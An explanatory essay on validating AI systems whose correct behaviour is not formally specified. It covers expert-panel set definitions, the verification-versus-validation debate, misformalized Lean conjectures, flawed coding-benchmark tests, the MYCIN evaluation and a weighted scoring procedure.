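# Validating AI systems when correct behaviour is not formalised and no expert knows it

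## What is compared when an AI system is validated?

Validating an AI system means checking whether it does what its field of use requires. For example, a hospital considering a diagnostic program needs to know whether the program's diagnoses are good, but very often no document lists the good diagnoses for every patient. Engineers distinguish validation from verification, which is checking a system against a written specification. A validator usually has no such specification and must find a substitute, commonly a group of human experts. The validator collects their answers or ratings and compares the system with them.

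Research on expert systems provides a compact vocabulary for this substitution. Expert systems were programs of the 1980s and 1990s into which engineers wrote a specialist's knowledge, mostly as rules. *Fundamental Considerations of Competence Assessment for Validation* (Knauf, Jantke and colleagues, 1998) describes the substitution using a few sets and the relations between them. Its basic definitions refer only to a system's inputs and outputs, so they apply to a language model or any other neural network as well as to a rule base.

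### Building the system right and building the right system

The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the usual distinction between validation and verification to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who in 1984 summed up validation as "am I building the right product?" and verification as "am I building the product right?" *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) similarly defines verification of expert systems as building the system right and validation as building the right system, wording it takes from a 1987 paper by O'Keefe and others.

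Not everyone uses "verification" and "validation" this way. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a committee's review of NASA's software, traces "verification" to the Latin for truth and "validation" to the Latin for being worth something, but notes that software practitioners of the day did not try to separate the two. *A TURING Test Scenario to Estimate an AI System's Validity* (Jantke, Knauf and Abel, 1997) cites a standard reference work used by cognitive scientists that nearly reverses the meanings, defining validation as determining the formal logical correctness of a conclusion and verification as collecting data to assess whether a hypothesis is true. So if someone says only that they "validated" a system, it is unclear which of the two checks they made.

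The distinction between verification and validation matters because a system can pass one and fail the other. O'Keefe and O'Leary give the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. If the programming language has an official standard, that standard fixes what the compiler must do, and a compiler that mistranslates a single legal program is invalid. Validating such a compiler is nearly as easy as verifying it. An expert system, by contrast, is both software and a model of somebody's knowledge, and no model is perfect. Even if its engineers remove every bug, so that the program applies its rules exactly as they intended, it may still give bad advice because the rules are bad, and verification cannot find that fault.

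O'Keefe and O'Leary add that a model may be valid for one application and not for another. The requirement therefore depends on the field of use, and a program may need to be validated again when it moves to a new field. They also distinguish validity from credibility, meaning the trust that users place in a system. A program that gives wrong advice can still be highly credible if it is fast and has an attractive interface.

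### Inputs, outputs and acceptable pairs

The formal vocabulary starts with two sets. The inputs, I, are all the questions or situations that somebody may properly put to the system. The outputs, O, are all the answers it could conceivably give. An input and an output together form a pair, such as a list of symptoms with a diagnosis, or a chess position with a move. Everything else in the vocabulary is a set of such pairs.

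The target behaviour, R, is the set of all pairs that are in fact acceptable. Whether a pair belongs to R depends on the field of use, for example on whether the treatment works or the move is sound, and not on whether anyone knows that it is acceptable. The system's behaviour, S, is the set of pairs that the system produces. The knowledge of expert i, E_i, is the set of pairs that this expert takes to be acceptable. The panel is the group of experts whose judgement the validator uses.

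Knauf and colleagues call R a relation rather than a function. A function gives each input exactly one output, as addition gives 12 for 7 and 5, but a relation may link an input to several outputs. The same symptoms can usually be interpreted in more than one way, and most chess positions offer several reasonable moves, so a correct system has some choice in its answers. Jantke and colleagues allow the further assumption that R is neither empty nor the set of all possible pairs. Without this assumption, R could make every answer wrong or every answer right.

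A test with one stored answer per question represents the target behaviour as a function, with only one correct output for each input. If a question has two acceptable answers and the test stores only one, a system that gives the other is marked wrong.

Talking about pairs can also make the comparison look easier than it is. O'Keefe and O'Leary contrast a quantitative model, whose numerical output anyone can subtract from an observed value, with a program that writes a page of tax advice. Deciding whether that page is as good as a human adviser's plan takes considerable expertise, and even an expert may find the difference hard to measure. In terms of pairs, the client and the page are either in R or not, but finding out which may take a day.

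Many systems have long exchanges with a person or with their surroundings, and each step may depend on the steps before. Jantke and colleagues point out that a chess player can reach the same position along different paths, with a different plan in mind each time, and may then continue differently. For such cases Knauf and colleagues replace R with a set B of sequences of pairs, which may be endless. An expert's experience is finite, so an expert counts as consistent here if each sequence he or she knows is the beginning of some sequence in B. The ideas are the same as for single pairs, where they are easier to see.

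### Consistency, completeness, competence, omniscience

Knauf and colleagues use four properties to assess how good an expert is. Each property compares E_i with R. In the table, in(R) is the set of inputs that R covers, meaning those with at least one acceptable output, and in(E_i) is the set of inputs to which the expert has an answer.

| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Every answer the expert gives is acceptable | E_i ⊆ R |
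| Completeness | The expert has some answer for every input that R covers | in(E_i) = in(R) |
| Competence | The expert is consistent and complete | both conditions |
| Omniscience | The expert knows every acceptable answer, and takes no other to be acceptable | E_i = R |

Consistency alone is not enough for expertise. Somebody who never answers anything is perfectly consistent, because the empty set is a subset of every set, and this is why Knauf and colleagues add completeness. Completeness alone is not enough either, because as the definition stands, a person who answers every question wrongly is complete. Only the two together amount to something one would call expertise, where the expert knows at least one acceptable answer to every admissible question and gives no unacceptable ones. Omniscience requires much more, since an omniscient doctor would know every sound treatment for each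 condition, while a competent one needs only one.

The same four properties apply to the system, with S in place of E_i. Knauf and colleagues regard S = R as the ideal and suggest that a user may in practice be content with a competent system. Many programs cannot reach the ideal simply because they return one answer to each question and some questions have two acceptable answers. Such a program cannot be omniscient, but it can still be fully competent.

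For a panel, the validator pools what the members know into the union of the E_i, the set of pairs that at least one member holds. The panel is competent if this union is consistent and complete, and omniscient if it equals R. (Jantke and colleagues use a stricter definition in their 1997 report, under which a team is competent only if the union equals R.) Pooling helps with completeness, since one member can fill another's gaps. It doesn't help with consistency, because the union lies inside R only if every E_i does, so one false belief held by one member makes the union inconsistent. Enlarging a panel therefore tends to add both coverage and errors.

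### Five inputs and two experts

A small invented example shows how the sets are related. A program advises people who repair heating boilers. It receives a description of a fault and names the part to inspect first. There are five descriptions, numbered 1 to 5, and four parts: the pump (a), the thermostat (b), the pressure valve (c) and the fuel supply (d). A description and a part form an acceptable pair if it is sound to inspect that part first for that fault.

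| Input | R | E_1 | E_2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,a), (1,b) | (1,a) | (1,b) | (1,a) |
| 2 | (2,b) | (2,b) | (2,b) | (2,b) |
| 3 | (3,a), (3,c)* | (3,a) | (3,a) | (3,c)* |
| 4 | (4,d) | (4,d) | no answer | (4,a) |
| 5 | (5,c) | no answer | (5,c) | (5,c) |

The asterisk marks the pair (3,c), which is acceptable although neither expert knows it.

Both experts are consistent, since everything in their columns also appears in the column for R. Neither is complete, because the first has no answer for input 5 and the second has none for input 4. Neither is therefore competent alone, but together they are. Their union is (1,a), (1,b), (2,b), (3,a), (4,d) and (5,c), which contains no error and covers all five inputs. The panel's area of competence, the inputs for which at least one member knows an acceptable output, is thus the whole of I. The panel is still not omniscient, because (3,c)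 is missing from the union. Both experts know that a is acceptable for input 3, but neither knows that c is too.

Experts 1 and 2 also disagree about input 1, and neither is wrong. If R were a function, one of them would have to be wrong.

The system is complete because it answers every input. It is not consistent, since (4,a) is not in R. On fault 4, it sends the repairer to the pump when the trouble is with the fuel. Four of its five answers are acceptable under R.

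### The comparison that validators can make

That last count used the column for R, which a validator does not have. The target behaviour is seldom written down, so the validator has only the answers of the two experts and the system. The obvious substitute for R is the union of E_1 and E_2. Knauf and colleagues use this union as the reference because, they say, R is not directly accessible.

The system scores lower against this reference than it should. Three of its answers, (1,a), (2,b) and (5,c), are in the union, but (3,c) and (4,a) are not. The answer (3,c) is a sound suggestion that the experts had not thought of, and (4,a) is a blunder, but comparing the sets does not distinguish them. If the engineers correct the blunder so that the system answers (4,d), the system is competent in the full sense but still matches the reference on only four of the five inputs.

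The comparison can also err in the system's favour. If expert 2 had wrongly believed that (4,a) was acceptable, the union would have contained that pair and the blunder would have counted as a success.

Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000) describe two gaps in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*. The first is between the target behaviour and what the experts know, and the second is between what the experts know and what the system does. Their method of testing and scoring addresses the second gap. They write that humans are not capable of bridging the first.

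How much a validator can conclude from matches and mismatches depends on what he or she assumes about the panel. If every member is consistent, the union lies inside R, so any system answer that appears in the union must be acceptable. Consistency alone does not show that a mismatched answer is wrong. For that, the validator must assume that the union contains all of R, meaning that the panel has missed no acceptable answer. Completeness only ensures that there is something to compare with for every input, so it supports neither conclusion. A competent panel like the one in the example can therefore confirm good answers, but it cannot establish that an answer is bad just because no member holds it.

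Both conclusions would follow if the panel were omniscient, as Knauf and colleagues assume when they set up their test in 1998. They repeat the assumption in 2000, but require only the team as a whole to be omniscient, not each expert. This is a very strong assumption, and they concede in the 1998 paper that looking for even a competent team may usually be unrealistic. One can read the assumption charitably as a simplification for getting the definitions started, but a score based on it will count (3,c) as an error.

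Experts may supply some of the missing knowledge when they see the system's answers. Jantke and colleagues observe that an expert who cannot solve a problem may still be able to say definitely whether a proposed solution is right. An expert who had never thought of the pressure valve for fault 3 might recognise it at once as a sensible place to start. A validator who collects only the experts' own answers will therefore tend to work with a smaller reference than one who also asks them to rate the answers of others. In the example, it is assumed that neither expert would recognise the pair (3,c) even when shown it. Jantke and colleagues think that such pairs certainly exist in chess, where there must be many positions with a good move that no expert yet knows. They conclude, leniently, that nobody should call a chess program invalid for failing to find such a move. They do not say how to score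 a program that does find one, and a plain comparison would count the move against the program because it is outside the union.

The assumptions about the panel are also hard to test. An expert is consistent if E_i lies inside R, and Knauf and colleagues hold that properties involving R cannot in general be proved. They apply this to the system, calling its consistency and completeness desirable but unprovable, and instead take behaviour like that of a competent expert as a strong indication that the system is competent too. But the experts' consistency also involves R, so the validator has to assume that the panel has the properties he or she wanted to check in the system.

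## Why can the correct behaviour not simply be written down?

If validators had the target behaviour R written down, they would not need a panel. A program could compare the system's behaviour S with R pair by pair, or a mathematician could try to prove that S lies inside R. Validators cannot count on either method because, as Jantke and colleagues explain, the target "might be far beyond formalizations", whereas S is completely formal. A program produces S and fixes which output follows from which input. This is also true of a neural network, which calculates its outputs from its inputs, its weights and, if it samples, the random numbers it draws. A proof that S lies inside R needs an exact description of both, and usually only S has one.

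They also argue that engineers turn to AI mostly in fields that have no commonly accepted standard of knowledge and no model against which a knowledge base could be proved correct. If such a model existed, the designers would have used it to build the system and would not have needed a knowledge-based one. In payroll, by contrast, the law fixes the deduction for every salary, so a programmer codes the law and no panel of accountants has to judge the results.

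This argument rules out a model that supplies the answers, but not every exact description of them. A validator may still lack R because people have never agreed on what correct behaviour is, because their definition is exact but too laborious for anyone to compute, or because the formal description they built the system to match differs from what they meant.

### No agreed definition

Good medical advice has no definition that all doctors and patients would accept. Suppose two doctors agree that a drug will probably give a patient four more months of life, with nausea on most days. One recommends it and the other advises against it. Further trials would not settle the matter, because the doctors disagree about what four such months are worth, and patients disagree about that too. A committee could write a guideline, but another committee could reasonably write a different one.

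Knauf and colleagues consider this normal in AI, because most of its fields of application lack an accepted model on which to base a correct specification. Meseguer and Preece, in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems with Formal Specifications*, argue for writing more specifications, but they also acknowledge that few exist. They attribute this to a lack of common understanding, since the users, experts and builders of a system often have different ideas of its task and describe it in different languages. When a field is too ill-defined to have a "gold standard", testers usually settle for a consensus among several experts.

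Even people who work on the same system can intend different things by it. *The Limits of Correctness* (Brian Cantwell Smith, 1985) describes a hypothetical chain of requests. The people want peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons. Further down the chain, a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. The program may do exactly what the technician intended and still bring the people no closer to peace. Smith asks whose intention should count but offers no formula for deciding.

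People can still agree on parts of R. Meseguer and Preece give two medical examples: a diagnostic program must not ignore a potentially fatal cause, however improbable, and a treatment program must not prescribe a dangerous dose. Such conditions exclude outputs that certainly lie outside R, but they do much less to identify good advice among the rest. For example, a treatment program that never prescribes anything would meet the second condition.

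### A definition that nobody can compute

Chess players agree on what winning means. Jantke and colleagues point out that chess has finitely many positions, so there must be a formal expression that determines whether a given move belongs to a winning strategy.

One can even describe how to find a winning move. One first marks every position in which the game is over as won, lost or drawn, and then works backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. One repeats this until no new position can be marked, and the rest are draws. A winning move is then any move from a won position to one that is lost for the opponent. But chess has far too many positions for anyone to carry this out for the whole game. Jantke and colleagues add that nobody knows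 a usable shortcut, and that the formal condition may be too complex to be feasible.

R is therefore completely definite for winning moves, but the validator still cannot look up whether a particular move is in it. Many open problems in mathematics are like this. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours one needs to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which describes a set of unsolved problems for testing AI systems, reports that mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Nobody has yet proved which of these is correct, and a longer or more careful definition of the number would not help, because the question is already precise.

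### A formal statement of the wrong requirement

Smith gives a small example of a faulty specification. Somebody wants a program that splits a number C into two factors and specifies that it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes the program and proves that it meets the specification. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, and for any other C it returns 1 and C. The proof is correct, but the person who wrote the specification forgot to exclude 1. Even with that condition added, the program may return −1 and −14.

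| Output for 14 | Meets "A × B = C" | Also meets "neither A nor B is 1" | Is what the user wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 and 14 | yes | no | no |
| −1 and −14 | yes | yes | no |

Let F be the set of all pairs that the written specification permits. Verification establishes that S ⊆ F, which means that the system never does anything the specification forbids. The user wants S ⊆ R, which follows if F ⊆ R, that is, if the specification permits only acceptable behaviour. But nobody can prove that F ⊆ R unless R already has a formal description.

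A specification can also be too strict, so that some acceptable pairs lie outside F. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its interior between 3 and 6 degrees. A good refrigerator would breach the contract if the customer put a toaster inside and switched it on. The contract would also be satisfied by a refrigerator that throws out projectiles when someone opens the door. Contracts between people work because both sides supply the missing conditions from common sense, and Smith doubts that anyone could list them all.

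### What a proof of correctness can establish

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station's radar signals were in fact reflecting off the moon, which had risen. The officers who assessed the threat did not believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Smith argues that the program worked correctly according to its designers' model of the world, but that the model was too simple because it left out radar echoes from the moon. He sees no reason to think that writing a formal specification and proving that the program met it would have revealed the omission, since the designers would have based the specification on the same model.

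Smith's general argument is that designers must begin with a model of the part of the world that concerns them, and that every model leaves things out and would be useless if it didn't. The designers then express both the specification and the program in terms of this model, and a proof of correctness shows that the two agree. Smith would call this "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". The proof does not test whether the model fits the real world, where the system lands aeroplanes and administers drugs. Simulation does not solve this problem, because a simulated world is also a model.

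The philosopher James Fetzer attacked program verification because a machine may not behave as the program's text implies, whereas Smith's concern is whether the model fits the situation in which people use the system. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, accepts that one can verify an algorithm by deduction, because an algorithm is a logical structure. But because a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, he concludes that a completely reliable proof of how it will perform is impossible even in theory. As Paulson (2025) explains Fetzer's reasoning in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, the program sits in the memory of a real machine, where what someone has proved about it in the abstract may fail to hold.

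Fetzer's article angered many people who worked on verification. In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten of them (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) accused him of attacking a straw man. They knew of no published claim that verification gives an absolute guarantee about hardware, and they pointed to technical papers that carefully set out its limits. Fetzer replied that the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare had made such a claim. He also distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. Both sides thus seem to accept that a proof cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do, but they still dispute whether anyone had claimed it could.

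The same year, the logician Jon Barwise tried to settle the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He treats verification as applied mathematics, which always depends on how well a model fits, and he calls confusing a model with the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification". In his view, the models of computers used in verification are better than most, because people built the computers and understand them well. Models of the surroundings and the users are much worse, since they may have to include what a user believes and wants, and he thinks modelling the solar system is easy by comparison. If he is right, Smith's objection matters a great deal for validation, much more than Fetzer's.

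Defenders of verification reply that it removes whole classes of error even if it cannot remove every error. Barwise reports that John Dobson and Brian Randell, who reviewed the dispute, took a proof of correctness to show only that certain kinds of error are impossible. If S ⊆ F, any unacceptable output must be one that the specification permits, so the reviewer need only worry about the specification. Crocker (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, adds that a specification should be much shorter and simpler than the program and should therefore contain far fewer errors. Smith accepts much of this, observing that people who attempt a proof have to state their model explicitly and often notice mistakes like the 1 and 14 while doing so.

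How useful this is depends on where the harmful errors are. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements" (quoted by the blogger egdaylight). She also held, much as Smith had, that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. If she is right about accidents, most of the danger comes from the difference between F and R.

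### Proofs of a different theorem

Smith makes an exception for mathematics. Its subject matter consists of models and abstract structures, so the question of whether the model fits the world hardly arises. Recent work with AI systems shows that even mathematicians find it hard to state formally what they mean, although one would expect formal statements to be most reliable in their field.

Much of this work uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows as stated in Lean, but the kernel does not check whether that statement expresses the conjecture a mathematician had in mind.

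*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of open problems in Lean, which Google DeepMind maintains, and uses "misformalization" for a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one. This can happen because an accurate and explicit informal text was mistranslated, because an accurate informal text omits details that Lean needs, or because the informal text does not state what its author intended. For a Lean expert who does not know the mathematical field, the second kind of error is harder to fix than the first, and the third is the hardest. Comparing the formal and informal texts exposes a translation error, but discovering that the original author meant something else takes information beyond those texts.

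Problem 978 in the collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős shows how an informal problem can leave out necessary conditions. It asks whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, infinitely many of the values f(n) are "(k−2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k−2 divides them. The answer is trivially no if k is 3, because the power is then 1 and the only whole numbers that no prime divides are 1 and −1, which f can reach only finitely often. It is also trivially no if some prime to the power k−2 divides every value of f. A mathematician would understand that the question is not about such cases, but people who tried to formalise it had to exclude them explicitly, along with values of k that are powers of two. After several attempts, they revised the informal problem as well.

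*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents the problem as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution found in the literature. The problem was stated vaguely on the website, and an initial proof settled one version, but it was not clear that Erdős had meant that version. Lean's kernel could check a proof of either version, but it could not be used to determine which one he had meant. The AI system Aristotle then worked from a response by another model, GPT-5.2 Pro, and produced a further Lean proof on January 6, 2026, after which the problem counted as fully resolved.

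An AI system may also write the formal statement that it proves. For *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), researchers gave AxiomProver a description of the conjecture in ordinary mathematical language and told it to state and prove the conjecture in Lean. It returned one file with the formal statement and another with the proof. There is no sign that the statement was wrong, but Lean's kernel checks only the proof, so a reader who wants to know whether AxiomProver proved Fel's conjecture has to compare the formal statement with the original description.

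*LeanMarathon* (2026) is more optimistic. It presents a system that translated seven theorems from two research papers, covering four Erdős problems, into Lean with complete proofs. It cites DeepMind's finding that only 6.5% of 200 graded AI-written candidate solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", and claims that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. A complete proof does exclude candidates with faulty reasoning, since the kernel would reject them, but it does not exclude a candidate that correctly answers the wrong question. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, more carefully notes that an accepted proof of an encoded or weakened formalisation does not by itself settle the intended conjecture.

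### Tests that reject correct programs

Software test suites are formal statements too. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI coding, a model receives the description of a problem in a real software project and changes the code to solve it. The change counts as a success if the code then passes the benchmark's tests. The tests therefore define a set F of acceptable changes, while R is the set of all changes that actually solve the problem.

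In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the auditors examined 138 of the 500 problems (27.6%), chosen because models often failed to solve them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because such tests make models fail and so are probably found mainly among the problems that models fail. But the audit does show that at least about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. Tests that accept wrong solutions would be found mainly among the problems that models pass, so the audit would tend to miss them.

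In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, and estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. This percentage is based on the whole public set, unlike the 59.4%, so the two figures don't show that the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are twice as reliable.

### Would more formalisation close the gap?

One obvious response to all these examples is to write better specifications, and Meseguer and Preece propose doing this in layers. Builders start with an informal description of the task, then derive a formal specification of the system's inputs and outputs, a formal specification of its inner workings, and finally the program. They can verify each formal layer against the one above it, and can often find mistakes before writing the program. The proposal is sensible, although Meseguer and Preece knew of no practical experience with it when they wrote. They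 also concede that somebody still has to turn the informal requirements into the first formal specification, and they suggest treating this as a separate problem.

Adding more specifications does not solve this problem. Suppose that a reviewer doubts the specification F and writes a stricter one, G, to check it against. A proof that F ⊆ G shows that F permits nothing that G forbids. To conclude that F permits only acceptable behaviour, R, the reviewer also needs G ⊆ R, which raises the same question about G that the reviewer had about F. A third specification would need the same check. At some point a person has to read a formal text, think about what the field requires, and judge whether the two agree.

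People who assemble formal problem sets do this. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, 50 of the 68 formal conjectures came from the Formal Conjectures library. Where the library had several statements of a problem, one author picked the one that represented it best. The same author reviewed the machine-written statements for the 17 problems the library lacked. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for a number, which did not fit a format where every statement must be proved or disproved, so three conjectures replaced it, one for each possible answer. *Formal Conjectures* describes regular AI runs on its statements, which either solve a problem or lead people to revise its wording. Such runs are good for finding faulty statements, but somebody has to recognise when a proof exploits an omission instead of answering the question.

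Formalisation does make this judgement much easier in some fields. The Lean files in *LeanMarathon* run from 3,988 to 14,592 lines, but a mathematician who trusts the kernel can skip the proofs and read only the theorems and the definitions they use. One careful reading of a statement then covers every proof of it. Where a field's requirements are short and stable, this saves much work, and the remaining risk of a misreading may be small.

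Formalising the requirement saves less work when it depends on endless unstated conditions, as with the refrigerator, or when people disagree about the requirement itself. Chess is already fully formalised, but the validator still lacks the answers. A hospital can write down a maximum dose and verify that a program never exceeds it, but people still have to judge case by case whether the program's advice within that limit is good.

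## How is a system scored from what a panel of experts knows?

When nobody can write down what good advice is, a validator has to ask experts for their opinions case by case and turn those opinions into a score. The developers of MYCIN faced this problem in the 1970s with an expert system that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism.

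### The blinded test of MYCIN

In the developers' first two studies, specialists read MYCIN's advice on 15 cases of blood infection and approved about 75% of it. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a later account by members of the project, explains why this figure was hard to interpret. The specialists knew they were judging a computer, and there were signs that they judged it more strictly than they would have judged a colleague. The developers had hoped for approval in at least 90% of cases, but they did not know what rating a human specialist would get.

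They designed a third study to deal with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from hospital records (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*). Eight people at Stanford University (five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student) prescribed a treatment for each case from a written summary. MYCIN did the same, and the treatment that the patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case.

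Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then evaluated the prescriptions. For each case, they wrote their own recommendation and rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The prescriptions were in random order and a uniform format, and the evaluators did not know that a computer had produced any of them.

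| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were favourable | Cases (of 10) with a favourable majority | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
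| Faculty 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored higher than the five faculty specialists whose expertise it was meant to match, who averaged 55.5%. But its lead over the best of them was only two ratings out of 80, and the study used only ten cases. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the evaluators rated all ten prescribers equally, but this doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The study supports the claim that outside experts found MYCIN's prescriptions about as acceptable as those of Stanford's faculty.

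The last column of the table uses a different reference, the organism that the laboratory eventually found, and would rank the prescribers differently. Faculty 5 never missed a treatable organism but had the lowest rating of any specialist, whereas Faculty 1 missed one and had the highest. Yu and colleagues did not want to rely on the organism alone, because a doctor who gives every patient several broad antibiotics will seldom miss it. The doctors who treated these patients gave two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed only one drug or none.

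### How much the evaluators disagreed

MYCIN failed to win approval from a majority of evaluators in three cases. In one, it prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis. Four evaluators had prescribed the same, but the other four wanted to add a second drug until the organism was known, and they rated penicillin alone as not acceptable. A different eight specialists could easily have turned this tie into a success or a clear failure.

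Such splits were common. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, two evaluators chosen at random agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, neither side had a two-thirds majority. The 59.1% agreement is not much higher than chance. The evaluators accepted 53.5% of all prescriptions, and two people who each accepted that share at random would agree about half the time.

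The developers looked for an explanation that would let them correct the scores, but didn't find one. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly over prescribers and cases. Pairs of evaluators who were about equally lenient did not agree noticeably more than other pairs, and the evaluators clustered only slightly into schools of thought.

Some evaluators also contradicted themselves. In 15 of the 800 ratings, an evaluator rejected a treatment identical to his own recommendation, and in 22 an evaluator gave different ratings to identical treatments from two prescribers. The developers suspected that the doses shown on the forms were part of the cause, since evaluators were supposed to judge only the choice of drug.

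Many evaluators' own recommendations matched one of the ten prescriptions, so the developers could also work out how the evaluators rated each other. The average rating was 69.9%. If the developers had insisted on 90%, the average evaluator would have failed along with MYCIN.

### One panel that solves and rates

Jantke and colleagues turned this kind of test into a general procedure. Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel (2002), in *A Framework for Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, name two main differences from the MYCIN study. In the procedure, a single panel both solves the cases and rates the solutions, tasks that the MYCIN team gave to separate groups. The procedure also weights each expert's opinion by how competent the expert seems to be on the case in question, instead of counting all opinions equally as the MYCIN team did.

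The procedure has four steps:

1. Each expert and the system solve every test case. An expert who has no solution may answer "unknown".
2. The validator removes the names and shuffles the solutions to each case.
3. Each expert rates every solution, including his or her own, as correct or incorrect and adds whether he or she is sure. An expert who feels unable to judge a solution may give no rating.
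4. The validator puts the names back and combines the ratings into a score.

With n experts and m cases, there are m(n + 1) solutions and n times as many ratings. For example, three experts and 100 cases give 400 solutions and 1,200 ratings.

With a single panel, the validator does not have to recruit a second one. Knauf and colleagues also favour this arrangement because they think a validator can learn a lot about experts by having them rate each other's answers without knowing whose they are. In the MYCIN study, an outside evaluator also solved the cases, but nobody rated his solution directly. The developers could reconstruct its rating afterwards only when it matched a prescriber's. Jantke and colleagues advise validators to choose experts with different and even contrary opinions, and to prefer people who did not help to build the system.

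### From ratings to a score

The validator first estimates how competent each expert is on each case. Jantke and colleagues estimate this separately for each case because experts have different training and experience, so someone who is excellent on one case may be weak on another. The estimate has five components, each between 0 and 1.

| Component | How the validator calculates it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
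| Self-estimate | Half for giving a solution instead of "unknown", and half for the share of the other solutions that the expert is willing to rate | 1/6 |
| Certainty | The share of the other solutions that the expert rates and is sure about | 1/6 |
| Consistency | 1 if the expert rates his or her own solution as correct, otherwise 0 | 1/6 |
| Stability | 1 if the expert is sure of that rating, otherwise 0 | 1/6 |
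| Others' ratings | Among the sure ratings that the other experts give this expert's solution, the share that are "correct" | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is the expert's competence on that case. The validator then takes the experts who are sure of their rating of the system's solution and computes the local validity, which is the system's score on the case:

local validity = (sum of the competences of the sure experts who rate the solution correct) ÷ (sum of the competences of all the sure experts)

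Unsure ratings drop out entirely, and if no expert is sure, the formula gives no value, because the denominator is zero.

The global validity is the average of the local validities over all test cases. It ranges from 0 (totally invalid) to 1 (totally valid), and the validator calls the system valid if its global validity reaches a chosen minimum, v_min. A plain average treats every case as equally important, so a system could make up for a fatal error with a good answer to a trivial question. Jantke and colleagues therefore allow the validator to give some cases more weight. Knauf and colleagues also calculate a separate validity for each possible output, which may be useful to users and managers. They calculate one for each rule too, which helps engineers find what to repair.

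The procedure does not set v_min, which depends on the field and the users. Jantke and colleagues note in a footnote that the same formula could be used to calculate an expert's "validity", but they leave it to psychologists to decide whether this should be done. The MYCIN studies suggest that validators should do it, because without knowing how experts score on the same cases, they have little basis for choosing v_min.

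### Three experts and a lone dissenter

Suppose experts A and B answer y to a test case, while expert C and the system answer z. Each expert rates their own answer as correct and the other as incorrect, and all three are sure.

| Expert | Answer | First four components | Others' ratings | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | y | 1 each | 1/2 (B approves, C does not) | 4/6 + 1/6 = 0.83 |
| B | y | 1 each | 1/2 (A approves, C does not) | 4/6 + 1/6 = 0.83 |
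| C | z | 1 each | 0 (neither approves) | 4/6 = 0.67 |

Only C approves of the system's answer, so the system's local validity is 0.67 ÷ (0.83 + 0.83 + 0.67), or 0.29. In a plain vote it would have scored one out of three, or 0.33.

The score does not depend on which answer is acceptable. The system scores 0.29 whether z is a blunder, z is the only sound answer, or both answers are acceptable, as often happens when the target behaviour is a relation. C has less weight than A because fewer colleagues agree with C, but that is evidence that C is incompetent only if the majority is usually right on cases like this one.

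The weighting always moves the score a little further towards the majority. If nine of ten experts reject the system's answer and all ten are sure, the score is 0.07 instead of 0.10. The effect stays small because an expert who answers confidently, rates everything and approves of their own answer has a competence of at least 0.67, even if every colleague rejects it.

The experts' certainty affects the score much more. If C had marked the approval of z as unsure, the system would have scored 0, because only A and B would have counted. If A and B had been unsure about z, the system would have scored 1, because only C would have counted. The procedure relies heavily on experts knowing when they are right, and it gives confident experts more influence than cautious ones.

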